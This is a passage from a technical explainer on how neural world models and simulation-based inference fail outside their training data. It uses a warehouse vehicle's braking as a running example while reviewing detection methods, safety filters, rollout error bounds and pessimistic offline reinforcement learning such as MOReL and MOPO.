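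These methods can be overconfident even when the simulator is correct. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested them on seven problems, from a toy model to gravitational waves, and checked how often regions with a stated probability of, say, 90% contained the true parameters. Every method produced regions that were too small in some settings, though averaging several networks helped. Hermans and colleagues point out that a method that ignores the data and returns the prior would pass this check perfectly.

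In *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) deliberately made the simulator wrong. They took 50 simulated observations from each of three models, altered each observation in four increasing steps, and compared the networks' posteriors with the exact ones.

In the simplest case that Cannon and colleagues tested, the simulator draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, and the networks receive the sample's average and standard deviation. The researchers added noise to the observed numbers in steps, and the second step raised their standard deviation to about 2.2. This should have made no difference, because the correct posterior depends only on the average. But simulated samples nearly always have a standard deviation within 0.2 of 1, so the networks had not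 been trained on values like 2.2. The posteriors from the two methods covered regions that did not overlap. Retraining with other random seeds always gave a similar decline, but the form of the error changed unpredictably, so nobody could correct for it.

The test on a model of market prices magnified 16 consecutive values in a series of 100 to imitate a shock like the one of February 2018. No method gave satisfactory results at every step. Ensembles helped in most cases, though sometimes an ensemble's results were less cautious than those of its average member. An older technique uses no neural network and keeps the parameters whose simulated data most resemble the observation. It was far more robust on the other two models but also became overconfident on this one.

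Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, studied a model of how people make quick decisions. They simulated 100 sets of reaction times and replaced 10% of the times in each set with either fast guesses, as from inattention, or very slow responses, as from a wandering mind. The median distance between the network's posterior and one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo rose from 0.25 on clean data to 0.55 with slow responses and 2.66 with fast guesses. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo used the same wrong model, so these figures measure only the harm from the network's extrapolation and leave out the further harm from the model being wrong.

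Inference with a learned likelihood can cause that second kind of harm by favouring whichever hypothesis makes the vaguest prediction when none fits the data. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) reviews a case in which the model has one parameter, θ, between −1 and 1, and predicts data with a variance of at least 1. The real data had a variance close to 0. The sensible answer is θ = 0, which brings the model's data as close as possible to the real data, but neural likelihood estimation put θ at the edge of its range. The model's data vary more when θ is near 1, so with 100 data points, the observation is about 7 standard deviations from the model's prediction at θ = 0 but only about 6 at θ = 1, even though the absolute mismatch is larger at θ = 1.

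### Learned priors and objects they have never seen

A neural prior fails differently, because it affects the posterior even where there is no observation to contradict it. Suppose the vehicle's `wetness_net` learned from nights without leaks, and for 3 a.m. it predicts a wetness of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A pipe bursts, the true wetness is 0.35, and a working sensor reads 0.35 with a standard error of 0.05. Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance gives a posterior mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The vehicle would treat a soaked floor as nearly dry, with high confidence, because the prior's standard deviation is smaller than the sensor's standard error.

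Comparing the reading with the prediction would reveal this, since the two differ by more than 5 standard deviations. A verifier could also leave out the prior and use the sensor's own 95% interval, 0.25 to 0.45, which is valid whatever happened in the pipe, provided the sensor model is right. That interval extends beyond the training data, so the vehicle would have to treat the floor as unfamiliar.

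Reconstructing images and signals is riskier, because the instrument often records fewer numbers than the image contains and the prior fills in the rest. Suppose a sensor reports a single number, the average of the wetness under the left and right wheels, and the prior was trained on evenly wet floors. If the sensor reads 0.2, the reconstruction shows 0.2 on both sides. A puddle of wetness 0.4 under the left wheels and a dry floor under the right ones would give the same reading, so comparing the reconstruction with the measurement cannot reveal the error. A verifier can still use the reading to limit how wet either side could be. Since wetness cannot be negative, neither side can be wetter than 0.4 if the sensor is exact, whatever the prior favours.

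The reconstruction may also look normal. Tsakonas and colleagues warn that a flow-matching model given an invalid input still produces a coherent prediction with little spread.

An experiment by Schmitt and colleagues comes close to testing a prior on absent objects. An image generator drew handwritten digits from a label and 20 numbers for style, such as slant. A second network had to recover the style from the picture. This second network trained only on the digits 0 to 4, in a narrow range of styles. The mismatch score measures how far the pictures' internal features are from those of the training pictures.

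| Test pictures | Error in the style | Mismatch score |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4, familiar styles | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Digits 0–4, extreme styles | 0.42 | 1.59 |
| Digit 7 | 0.99 | 3.79 |
| Digit 9 | 0.75 | 5.70 |

The score flagged every unfamiliar group but did not rank them by error, since the digit 9 had the highest score and the smallest error of the five new digits. When the network also received the digit's label, extreme styles gave an error of 0.90 with a score of only 0.17. A developer should therefore use such a score to reject data, not to estimate how wrong the answer is.

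### Remedies, and what a verifier can still bound

The table applies each remedy to the vehicle's stop of 3.1 m, where the correct posterior for the wet floor is 0.003.

| Remedy | Posterior for the wet floor | Can a verifier bound the result? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | No |
| "None of the above" branch | 0.67 | Only with a proven limit on the branch's likelihood |
| Broadened likelihood (square root) | 0.25 | No |
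| Check of observed against simulated data | 0.68, with no alarm | Only the rate of false alarms |
| Search restricted to the known region | 0 | Yes, if the true floor is in the region |
| Likelihood anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.72 | Yes |

A "none of the above" branch is an extra hypothesis that spreads its probability over all outcomes. Here it has 5% of the prior and covers distances from 0 to 10 m evenly, which gives each 20 cm band a likelihood of 0.02. If the vehicle needed 4.0 m to stop, both floors would have a likelihood of practically zero and the branch would take nearly all the posterior. The branch doesn't help when a false hypothesis explains the observation well. It does nothing about the stop of 3.1 m, because the network gives that stop a high likelihood. The branch works better if the developer removes the network's predictions for the corner and gives the corner's prior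 to the branch. The posterior for the corner is then 5%, but that figure depends on the even spread, which is an assumption.

Broadening the likelihood means raising it to a power below 1, so each observation counts for less. In the example, this pulls the answer back towards the prior, which happens to be right, but after the three stops on worn tyres the posterior for the wet floor would still be 93%. Kelly and colleagues report in their review that this remedy has generally been ineffective or even harmful for likelihoods learned from simulations, since it can widen the posterior but cannot move its peak.

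A more flexible approach adds an explicit error to the model. Kelly, Nott and colleagues (2023), in *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference*, gave each summary of the data an adjustment that is probably near zero but can be large. The search infers the adjustments together with the parameters:

p(θ, Γ | s) ∝ q(s − Γ | θ) · p(θ) · p(Γ)

where s is the observed summary, Γ the adjustment and q the learned likelihood. In one test, a fifth of the data had 2.5 times the spread that the model assumed. The ordinary method gave almost no support to the true parameter, while the adjusted one centred on it and also showed which summary did not fit. On another problem, the adjustments raised the running time from about 10 minutes to 20. The method was still overconfident in two of four tests. Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior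 Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, apply the same idea to networks that output the posterior directly.

A verifier can compute with such an error model, but the result is a bound only if somebody has proved a limit on the error. Such a limit could exist inside the vehicle's known region, such as the 2.5 cm derived earlier from smoothness, but none exists in the corner. With the 2.5 cm limit, the verifier would take the highest and lowest likelihood over all shifts up to that size.

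Checks of observed against simulated data take little compute and are worth running. Schmitt and colleagues compress each data set with a network, compare the result with the same features of simulated data, and set the threshold to give 5% false alarms. They tried the test on a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic. It raised an alarm 63% of the time when given a single time series from a version of the epidemic without carriers, and almost always when given five. The real German data from March and April 2020 passed, and they concluded that the model was adequate. With one series, a pass is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test would have missed the absence of carriers 37% of the time.

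A check can also miss a fault if it relies on the faulty network. With that network included, the vehicle's model gives a stop of 3.0 m or longer a probability of about 6%, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate does not detect the fault. A neural posterior that lies outside the range the prior allows reveals a fault without any test, because correct inference can never produce one. *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2023) shows an example.

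A check does not repair the posterior, whether it passes or fails. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) points out that the size of the gap between real and simulated data does not determine how to correct the inferred parameters. Methods that force the two kinds of data to match can change what the parameters mean.

The simplest way to prevent exploitation is to restrict the search. *Neural Surrogate HMC* (2024) sets the prior to zero or nearly zero outside a "trusted region" around the training data. *LINNA* (2022), a tool that replaces slow theoretical models with networks, never lets its network extrapolate. It trains a rough network, searches with a broadened likelihood to avoid missing the right area, runs the slow model on the points it finds, and retrains. This works because the slow model can supply correct answers. But Cannon and colleagues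 warn that when the real data are unlike any simulation, repeated rounds of simulation can make matters worse, because a bad early posterior concentrates later simulations in the wrong area.

The cost of a restricted search is that it cannot find a truth outside its region. If the floor's wetness really is 0.35, the vehicle will conclude that it is dry. A verifier therefore has to add the excluded probability back:

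P(harm | data) ≤ P(harm | data, inside) + P(outside | data)

The network cannot supply the last term, but an interval can. Let π be the prior probability of everything outside the region, U the highest likelihood there that nobody can rule out, and Z the sum of prior times likelihood over the hypotheses inside. Then

P(outside | data) ≤ πU / (πU + Z)

If the likelihoods inside also have error limits, the verifier uses their lowest values in Z. This is inference with a set of probabilities instead of a single distribution, and it fits the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, whose world models already return sets.

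Even ordinary data can widen the interval. Suppose the vehicle makes normal stops on a dry floor, and the network gives each one a likelihood of 0.8. With U = 1, the upper limit for "outside" is 6% after one stop and 33% after ten. The limit rises because the unknown likelihood might be 1 every time, so an untested hypothesis could always have predicted the data better than the network, even when the network predicts well.

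A developer can make the interval useful by finding a lower U. If staff made 300 test stops at 2.8 m/s on a floor of wetness 0.35 and none ended between 3.0 and 3.2 m, the 95% upper limit on U would be about 0.01. This would lower the maximum posterior for the wet floor after the original stop from 72% to 2.6%.

A spare wetness sensor with a trustworthy model would do even better, and it would need no tests in the corner. Suppose the sensor reads "dry" with probability 0.9 on a dry floor and 0.001 on a floor of wetness 0.35, and its errors on a dry floor are independent of the stopping distance. If it reads "dry", the upper limit falls to 0.3%. The network's likelihood for the wet floor can still be anything up to 1, but the reading and the distance together can't be more probable on that floor than the reading alone, which has probability 0.001.

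## Tracking uncertainty over many predicted steps

The vehicle's `stopping_net` predicts a whole stop at once. If the vehicle also had to steer around shelves while braking, the developer would need a world model that predicts its motion in small steps, say a twentieth of a second each. Each prediction is fed back in as the next input, and the resulting sequence of predictions is called a *rollout*. A long stop takes about 50 steps.

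Errors too small to notice in one step can become dangerous over a rollout. In the missing corner, a stop from 2.8 m/s needs 4.0 m, but the earlier ensemble predicted 3.1 m. Suppose a step-by-step model makes the same error because it overestimates the deceleration by a constant amount. Its predicted position is then off by 0.4 mm after one step, 4 cm after ten steps and 90 cm by the end of the stop.

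### Why a check on single steps is not enough

Let ε be the largest error the model can make in one step, and let L be the most by which the real system can multiply a difference between two states in one step. The error e after each step is at most the old error, multiplied by L, plus a new one:

e₍ₜ₊₁₎ ≤ L · eₜ + ε

After H steps the error is at most ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1), or εH if L is exactly 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this kind of result to a 2018 analysis by Asadi and colleagues. With an ε of 1 mm and 50 steps, the limit depends heavily on L:

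| L | Limit on the error after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 cm |
| 1 | 5 cm |
| 1.05 | 21 cm |
| 1.1 | 1.2 m |

The formula applies only if ε holds at every state in the rollout. The model predicts those states itself, so an early error can move the rollout outside the known region, where nobody has established an ε.

A detector calibrated on single steps also has a higher false-alarm rate on rollouts. If it flags 5% of familiar steps, and the flags are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 92% of familiar 50-step rollouts. A more serious problem is that it can miss a badly wrong rollout that passes only through familiar states, because it doesn't check whether the real vehicle would be in those states.

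### Models that predict physical states

Some world models predict physical quantities directly, such as positions, speeds and joint angles. When their rollouts go wrong, they often become obviously unstable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) let such rollouts continue until the numbers overflowed. Errors exploded in 16 of 18 setups without layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside a network. With layer normalisation, errors did not explode, and a threshold on the ensemble's uncertainty reliably separated the regions with severe errors from the rest.

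*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025) introduced Infoprop, which also keeps a running total. At each step, it estimates how much information about the real state the model's error has destroyed and adds that loss to the total. It ends the rollout if the loss in one step exceeds the 99th percentile of losses on real data, or if the total exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile. On a simulated hopping robot, Infoprop's rollouts lasted up to 100 steps and stayed close to the real data, while those of two earlier methods stopped at 10 or 11 steps.

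*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes a related safety filter, UPSi, which surrounds the predicted path with a tube of possible states that widens at each step. The filter lets an action through only if the tube stays among safe states and inside a "certain set" where the ensemble agrees. In a test on a simulated cart with a pole, the tube contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories. That test assumed that the developer knows how sharply the real dynamics can bend. The simpler version tested during learning drops this assumption but loses the formal guarantee.

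Both methods assume that the ensemble's average prediction is nearly unbiased wherever its members agree. That assumption fails in the vehicle's corner, where five networks predicted the same wrong distance.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

A world model that works from camera images usually compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and predicts the next latent state. A common design is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which is used in Dreamer, a family of systems that learn behaviour from rollouts. An encoder corrects the latent state at every step while images are arriving, but a rollout has no new images, so nothing corrects its predictions.

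In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement keeps up with the error in these rollouts. They used two versions of the RSSM, one with continuous latent states and one with categorical latent states, on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. For each task and version, they trained five models from different random seeds, each with an ensemble of five extra networks that predicted the next latent state.

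For each model, they chose the ten starting states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most, then ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state. A decoder converted the latent states into body positions. A simulator ran the same actions from the same starting state to get the true positions.

| Starting states | Disagreement during the rollout | Error in body position |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Low throughout | Grew |
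| Unfamiliar | High at first, then quickly fell to the familiar level | Grew |

When the models received images, the error stayed small from familiar starting points and shrank from unfamiliar ones, so the decoder cannot be the main cause of the growing error.

Berger and colleagues attribute the falling disagreement to an *attractor* effect, in which the transition network pulls rollouts towards latent states that were common in training. The ensemble was trained on plenty of data there, so its members' predictions agree even though the real body is in a different state. Two-dimensional plots of the rollouts show this drift, but they call the plots observations rather than definitive findings. For contrast, they plotted an ensemble that predicts physical states for a similar simulated cheetah. Its rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable, with high disagreement.

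The researchers picked the unfamiliar starts because disagreement there was high, so some of its later fall could be due to chance. This does not explain the results from the familiar starts, where the error grew but disagreement hardly changed. The familiar starts are more worrying for a guarantee because a detector would have accepted them too.

Berger and colleagues also checked the rollouts' predicted reward, the score that the agent learns to maximise. They compared it with the reward that the simulator gave for the same actions, from 1,000 random starts per model. Without images, the predictions were systematically too high. A trained agent spends most of its time in states where it does well, so a rollout that drifts towards familiar states probably also drifts towards high rewards.

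The vehicle's data would have the same bias if nearly all the recorded stops ended safely. A rollout that begins on a soaked floor could drift to a damp one within a few steps and end in an ordinary stop, with the networks' predictions agreeing for most of the steps. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone cannot fix this, and that developers will have to change how latent models represent motion. They tested only RSSMs, so other designs may behave differently.

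### A filter that treats uncertainty as failure

A *safety filter* checks each action that a controller or human operator proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a safety filter built on a Dreamer-type model. UNISafe uses *reachability analysis* to find the states from which failure is unavoidable.

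1. **Score each transition.** An ensemble predicts the next latent state from the current state and action, and its disagreement is u.
2. **Set a threshold c.** For each held-out trajectory, find the level that 95% of its disagreement scores stay below. A conformal threshold over these levels then limits false alarms on familiar trajectories.
3. **Combine the two dangers.** The safety margin is the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ(c − u). A classifier supplies ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure it recognises, and κ is a positive constant. The margin is therefore also negative when the model is too uncertain.
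4. **Look ahead.** In rollouts of at most 20 or 30 steps, learn the value V(z), the worst margin the system will meet from state z if it acts as well as possible:

V(z) = min{ margin(z), maxₐ V(next state after action a) }

5. **Filter the actions.** Allow the proposed action if V stays above a small limit afterwards, and otherwise use a learned fallback action. If even the fallback is too uncertain, stop the robot and ask for help.

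Seo and colleagues compared this with an otherwise similar filter that ignored uncertainty.

| Test | Result measured | Ignoring uncertainty | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, 181 difficult starts | Stayed safe | 63% | 82% |
| Simulated robot arm pulling a block from a stack, 1,000 starts | Failed | 30% | 20% |
| Real robot arm playing Jenga, 50 attempts | Tower collapsed | 82% | 8% |

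The Jenga attempts replayed action sequences that had all brought the tower down before. In the block test, the arm failed 41% of the time with no filter. Because UNISafe was cautious, 8% of attempts ran out of time, compared with 1% for the other filter. A version of UNISafe that did not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty failed slightly less often, at 18%, but left 28% of attempts unfinished.

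The method relies on the assumption that disagreement reveals when a rollout has become unreliable. The results of Berger and colleagues weaken that assumption more in some situations than in others. Seo and colleagues already knew that a rollout can return to familiar states by mistake. In one example, the predicted car entered an obstacle that the data covered poorly, then jumped to a safe place. They therefore score the state and action together instead of only the predicted state. The value V also keeps the worst margin along the path, so later agreement cannot cancel an earlier alarm.

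This design should handle a rollout that makes one clearly unfamiliar move and then returns to familiar states. It gives much less protection when error builds up from a familiar start and no single step exceeds the threshold. The filter would then learn V from wrong futures without any penalty for uncertainty. New images keep the estimate of the current state accurate while the robot is working, but they do not correct a value function learned earlier from bad rollouts. The Jenga result is good evidence that the filter helps with that task, but it does not show how well the filter handles error that builds up slowly.

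### Multiplying trust along the rollout

LucidWM, which Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, keeps a record of earlier uncertainty as the rollout continues. It works with models whose latent state consists of categorical variables. In an ordinary model of this kind, the *transition head* turns the network's outputs into a probability for each class. LucidWM first turns them into evidence counts, an evidential method of the kind described earlier. If the counts add up to S, the *doubt* in that step is

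u = W / (W + S)

where W is a constant, usually 2. Evidence of 8 gives a doubt of 0.2, and evidence of 198 gives 0.01. DreamerV3's ordinary head in effect uses a doubt of 0.01 for every transition, as if it had always seen 198 similar examples.

As with the earlier evidential methods, fitting the data does not determine S, so training adds a penalty. Here the penalty pulls the evidence towards zero, which should leave evidence only for state-action pairs that the training data support.

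The *trust* in a step is (1 − u)/(1 − 0.01), which equals 1 when doubt is at its minimum of 0.01. LucidWM multiplies the trust of all the steps so far. If every step has a trust of 0.98, the product after 50 steps is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

| Rollout of 50 steps | Trust in the last step | Product after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Two steps at 0.61, the rest at 1 | 1 | 0.37 |

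The second row resembles a rollout that briefly leaves the training distribution and then returns. A check on only the last step would accept it, but the product stays low. Wen and colleagues also considered passing uncertainty through the latent state, but found that the effect of an uncertain step would almost disappear one step later.

The product is not the probability that a rollout is correct, because trust would stay at 1 if every step had the minimum doubt, however long the rollout ran and however much error built up. Doubt is usually above the minimum. In one cheetah run it averaged 0.096 at the last checkpoint, which would reduce trust to about 0.26 after 15 steps and 0.01 after 50, even if nothing unusual happened.

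Much of what the product measures is therefore the length of the rollout. When Wen and colleagues discarded the least trusted fifth of steps from 15-step rollouts, the remaining error fell, but discarding the deepest steps worked about as well. Trust still helped when they compared steps at the same depth. Discarding the least trusted fifth removed 11% of the error, averaged over ten runs, compared with 3.6% when they used the entropy of the prediction instead.

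The two best-known results come from small tests. LucidWM raised an alarm before each of 20 consecutive falls by a simulated cheetah, typically four steps ahead, while an alarm based on the entropy of the same predictions never went off. If the falls were independent, this result would put the 95% lower confidence limit on the detection rate for that task at about 86%. The alarm tracked uncertainty as the cheetah moved, so the test does not show how well LucidWM tracks uncertainty over a rollout of 50 predicted steps.

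In the other test, an agent in a maze entered a dead end that the researchers had repainted after training. It reached the goal in 362 steps when it ignored its uncertainty, and in 190 when a rule made it turn around after three uncertain frames. This was a single pair of runs, and turning back helped because the repainted area was a dead end. If the goal had been there, the same rule could have slowed the agent. Stronger evidence comes from two altered mazes, where 143 of 145 such turns happened inside the altered rooms.

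A larger test used Crafter, a survival game, where the agent chose among eight predicted futures, each 15 steps long. Over 50 seeds, weighting these futures by trust reduced deaths by about 7%, from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps.

Wen and colleagues also provide some independent support for the concern about ensembles. They replaced every action in a rollout with a random one and measured how much each uncertainty score changed. On DreamerV3, which uses an RSSM, disagreement among five transition heads changed by between −9% and +4%, depending on the task, while LucidWM's doubt score rose by 30% to 133%. On a transformer-based model, the same kind of disagreement rose fourfold in the walker task, so the weakness seems to depend on the model's design. But random actions keep pushing a rollout into unfamiliar states, which is easier to detect than slow drift under a trained policy. Repeating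 the 50-step test from familiar starts with LucidWM would be very useful.

### Choosing a length, a cut-off and a comparison

If safety depends only on the final stopping distance, the developer should predict that distance directly, as `stopping_net` does, so that errors don't compound across steps. The extra error from a rollout is justified only when safety also depends on the path.

To choose a maximum length, the developer can start the model from held-out stops, feed it the recorded actions without corrections, and measure the error at every depth. The limit is the last depth at which even the large errors fit within the safety margin. A model can predict well at first and fail later. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compared three models of robot tasks whose reconstructions were similar at first. By step 100, one model's predictions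 were severely corrupted in all three examples from one benchmark. Longer rollouts still produced better policies within the range tested, but errors that are acceptable in training can invalidate a safety bound, so success in training is not evidence that a length is safe for verification.

Within that maximum, the rollout can stop earlier when uncertainty rises. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) does this during training, using either an ensemble or dropout. For a safety check, the developer should use three limits together:

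- **One step:** stop if a single transition is too unfamiliar.
- **Running total:** stop if many slightly doubtful steps add up.
- **Length:** stop at the tested maximum even if every score is low, because disagreement can miss slow drift.

Once a rollout has stopped, a later fall in uncertainty should not restart it. The developer should also calibrate the limits on whole rollouts. If the conformal threshold were set using the highest score from each held-out rollout, only about 5% of familiar rollouts would stop early, instead of 92%. Seo and colleagues found that thresholds based on the highest score missed too many unfamiliar transitions, so they used the 95th percentile of the scores in each trajectory. That catches more unfamiliar transitions, but lets a familiar trajectory exceed the threshold on one step in 20. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews many remedies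 for compounding error and concludes that none eliminates it.

The vehicle should store its predictions as it drives and compare them with what happens one, ten and 50 steps later. It should compare physical quantities such as speed, because the encoder might give two different situations nearly the same latent state. In the corner stop, the real vehicle is only 0.014 m/s faster than predicted after one step, which sensor noise could easily hide. After ten steps the difference is 0.14 m/s, and the vehicle still has about 2.7 m to travel. The speed sensor must not depend on the wheels, since they are sliding. An error that appears only after 50 steps is too late to help with that stop, but the developer can use it to shorten the maximum prediction length before the next stop.

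## Writing a guarantee that holds only inside the known region

The vehicle's developer now has a region where held-out stops support the network's predictions, and a detector that flags most stops outside it. These do not yet provide a guarantee, because the vehicle can leave the region and nothing limits the network's error there. The standard solution is to count leaving the region as a failure, even if no harm follows. The developer then bounds the probability of harm or exit, and relies on the model only until the vehicle first leaves the region.

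### The first-exit bound

Let K be the known region, written as a set of pairs of a state and an action. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose that for every pair in K, the model's distribution over the next state is within α of the real one by this measure. We can then compare a real run and a modelled run of the same policy over T steps:

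1. Start both runs in the same state, so that the policy chooses the same action in both.
2. If that pair is in K, draw the two next states jointly, so that they differ with probability at most α. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) gives the standard fact behind this step. Two distributions always allow a joint draw in which the results differ with probability equal to their total variation distance.
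3. Repeat until the runs differ, leave K or reach step T.

The chance that the runs differ before the first exit is at most 1 − (1 − α)^T, which is never more than Tα. If they do not differ, any harm before the exit happens in both runs or in neither, and so does the exit itself. Therefore

P_real(harm or exit) ≤ P_model(harm or exit) + Tα

Any harm after an exit is already included in "harm or exit", so the right-hand side also limits the real probability of harm.

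Using the model to calculate the chance of leaving K, the region where it is reliable, is not circular, because the model makes every prediction it needs from inside K, including the last one before the exit. It must correctly predict how often the vehicle arrives at 2.8 m/s on a soaked floor, but its predictions of what happens next can be completely wrong. The argument would be circular if the developer based K on the model's own confidence, because α would then have no independent support.

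The guarantee therefore depends on someone having established α, which must be very small for long runs. A step-by-step model with 50 steps per stop takes 5,000 steps in a shift of 100 stops. To keep Tα at 0.1%, α must be 1 in 5 million. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives the same limit on the error after many steps, but its bound for a model that predicts the final value directly has no factor for the number of steps. This is another reason to predict a whole stop at once when only the stopping distance matters.

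### MOReL and the HALT state

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, built a learning method on this argument. It is a method for *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns a policy from recorded data without further trials. To keep the policy from exploiting the learned model's errors, MOReL changes the model:

- A detector labels a state-action pair "known" if somebody can guarantee that the model is within α of reality there. It labels all other pairs "unknown", even where the model happens to be accurate.
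- Any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the system can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step.
- The policy then trains on this *pessimistic model*.

The main theorem compares the value of any policy in the pessimistic model, J_pess, with its value in the real world, J_real. The value is the expected sum of rewards, with each later step multiplied by another factor of γ, which is slightly below 1. If rewards lie between −R and R and HALT gives −R, then

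J_pess ≤ J_real + 2R·d₀/(1 − γ) + 2γR·α/(1 − γ)²

J_pess ≥ J_real − 2R·d₀/(1 − γ) − 2γR·α/(1 − γ)² − 2R·E[γ^τ]/(1 − γ)

where d₀ is the total variation distance between the real and assumed starting states, and τ is the step at which the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real world.

A safety guarantee needs the first inequality, which shows that a policy with a high value in the pessimistic model cannot do much worse in reality. This inequality has no term for exits because the pessimistic model already assigns them the worst possible reward. The second inequality limits how far the pessimistic model can undervalue a good policy, and it does include a term for exits. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, values range from −100 to 100. A first exit at step 50 adds 121 to the possible undervaluation, while one at step 500 adds only 1.3.

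With the same numbers, an α of 0.0001 contributes an error of about 2. An α of 0.01 contributes 198, almost the whole range, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Part of that error comes from loose algebra, since an intermediate line in the proof by Kidambi and colleagues gives 99.5 instead. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) also finds that the usual bounds overestimate how errors compound, and derives the tightest possible one. But for small α, the intermediate line and the final theorem give nearly the same error, so tighter algebra does not remove the need for an accurate model.

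Discounting is also a poor fit for safety, because at γ = 0.99 a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. The vehicle's developer should therefore use the undiscounted bound over a fixed shift.

The larger problem is that the theorem requires a detector with guaranteed accuracy, while the working version of MOReL relies on agreement among four trained networks. It calls a pair known if no two of their predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold. In the vehicle's earlier ensemble of five, the largest difference between predictions was 4 cm for an ordinary stop at 2 m/s, 170 cm at 4.5 m/s and 2 cm in the missing corner. Any threshold that accepts the ordinary stop therefore also accepts the corner, where the prediction is 90 cm too short.

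In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found the same weakness in a simulated car. They trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery zone that made the car move 1.5 times as fast as the model expected. Ensemble disagreement stayed low, and a safety filter that relied on it let the car hit an obstacle. But the model's prediction errors rose as the car entered the zone, and a filter based on those errors steered the car away in time.

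MOReL still worked well in its own tests on simulated robots, with the best score on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and data set, compared with 5 for the next best method. A policy's value in the pessimistic model never rose much above its real value. This is evidence that the method limits exploitation on those tasks, but it does not establish an α for any of them.

### Soft penalties, and whether pessimism is worth it

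Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the hard stop with a penalty. If u(s, a) is an upper limit on the model's error for state s and action a, the policy trains on the reward

r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

With a suitable λ, the policy's value under this reward is a lower bound on its real value. A policy can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states without halting. This helped on two tasks that required new behaviour. In one, a simulated cheetah had to learn to jump using only data from running. MOPO scored 4,017, while the best episode in the data scored 1,809.

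A penalty is harder to turn into a promise about harm, because enough reward can outweigh it. If a fast stop on a wet floor saves time worth 6 points and the penalty is 5, the policy will choose the fast stop. The proof also requires u to bound the error everywhere. In practice, Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and they acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to do so. For the vehicle, that estimate would be around 5 cm for the ordinary stop and 8 cm in the corner, so the penalty would hardly discourage a 90 cm error. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted the method to real robots, which shows that it is practical but does not prove that the estimate bounds the error.

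A sensible compromise is a hard stop outside the region and a penalty inside it. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this design because ensemble disagreement may be meaningless far from the data. Its bound mainly limits lost performance, measured as how much worse the learned policy is than the best one. The bound has one term for errors inside the region and another for the probability of ever leaving it. The method's average benchmark score was 80.8, against 80.0 for the strongest rival and 70.3 for MOPO.

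Pessimism can make policies safer in ways their designers did not plan. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated hopping robot with rewards that were all zero, random or the reverse of the true ones. The policies often outperformed the one that had collected the data, and kept the robot upright for longer. A pessimistic learner tries to stay within its data, and the recordings often ended when the robot fell, so staying within them favoured staying upright. The paper proves that such a learner is safe, whatever its rewards, if it is pessimistic enough and the data contain only safe states. It also warns that a harmful bias in the data can lead to a bad policy even when the reward is correct.

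*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* provides the best evidence against pessimism. Its method, NEUBAY, treats an ensemble as a set of possible worlds and maximises the average result across them. On 33 data sets it did about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, with new best scores on seven, and it was strongest where the recorded behaviour was poor. A gambling example with two levers best shows why. The data cover only one lever, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent never tries the other lever, while an agent like NEUBAY's tries it briefly and keeps using it if it pays better.

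That is good advice when a failed trial loses a little reward, but the vehicle's untested action is a fast stop on a wet floor in front of a barrier. Averaging over possible worlds also does not limit harm in the actual one. Even NEUBAY cuts its rollouts short when uncertainty passes a threshold. Its results give reason to expect that pessimism will reduce performance, and the developer has to decide whether a bound is worth that loss.

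### The braking budget for one shift

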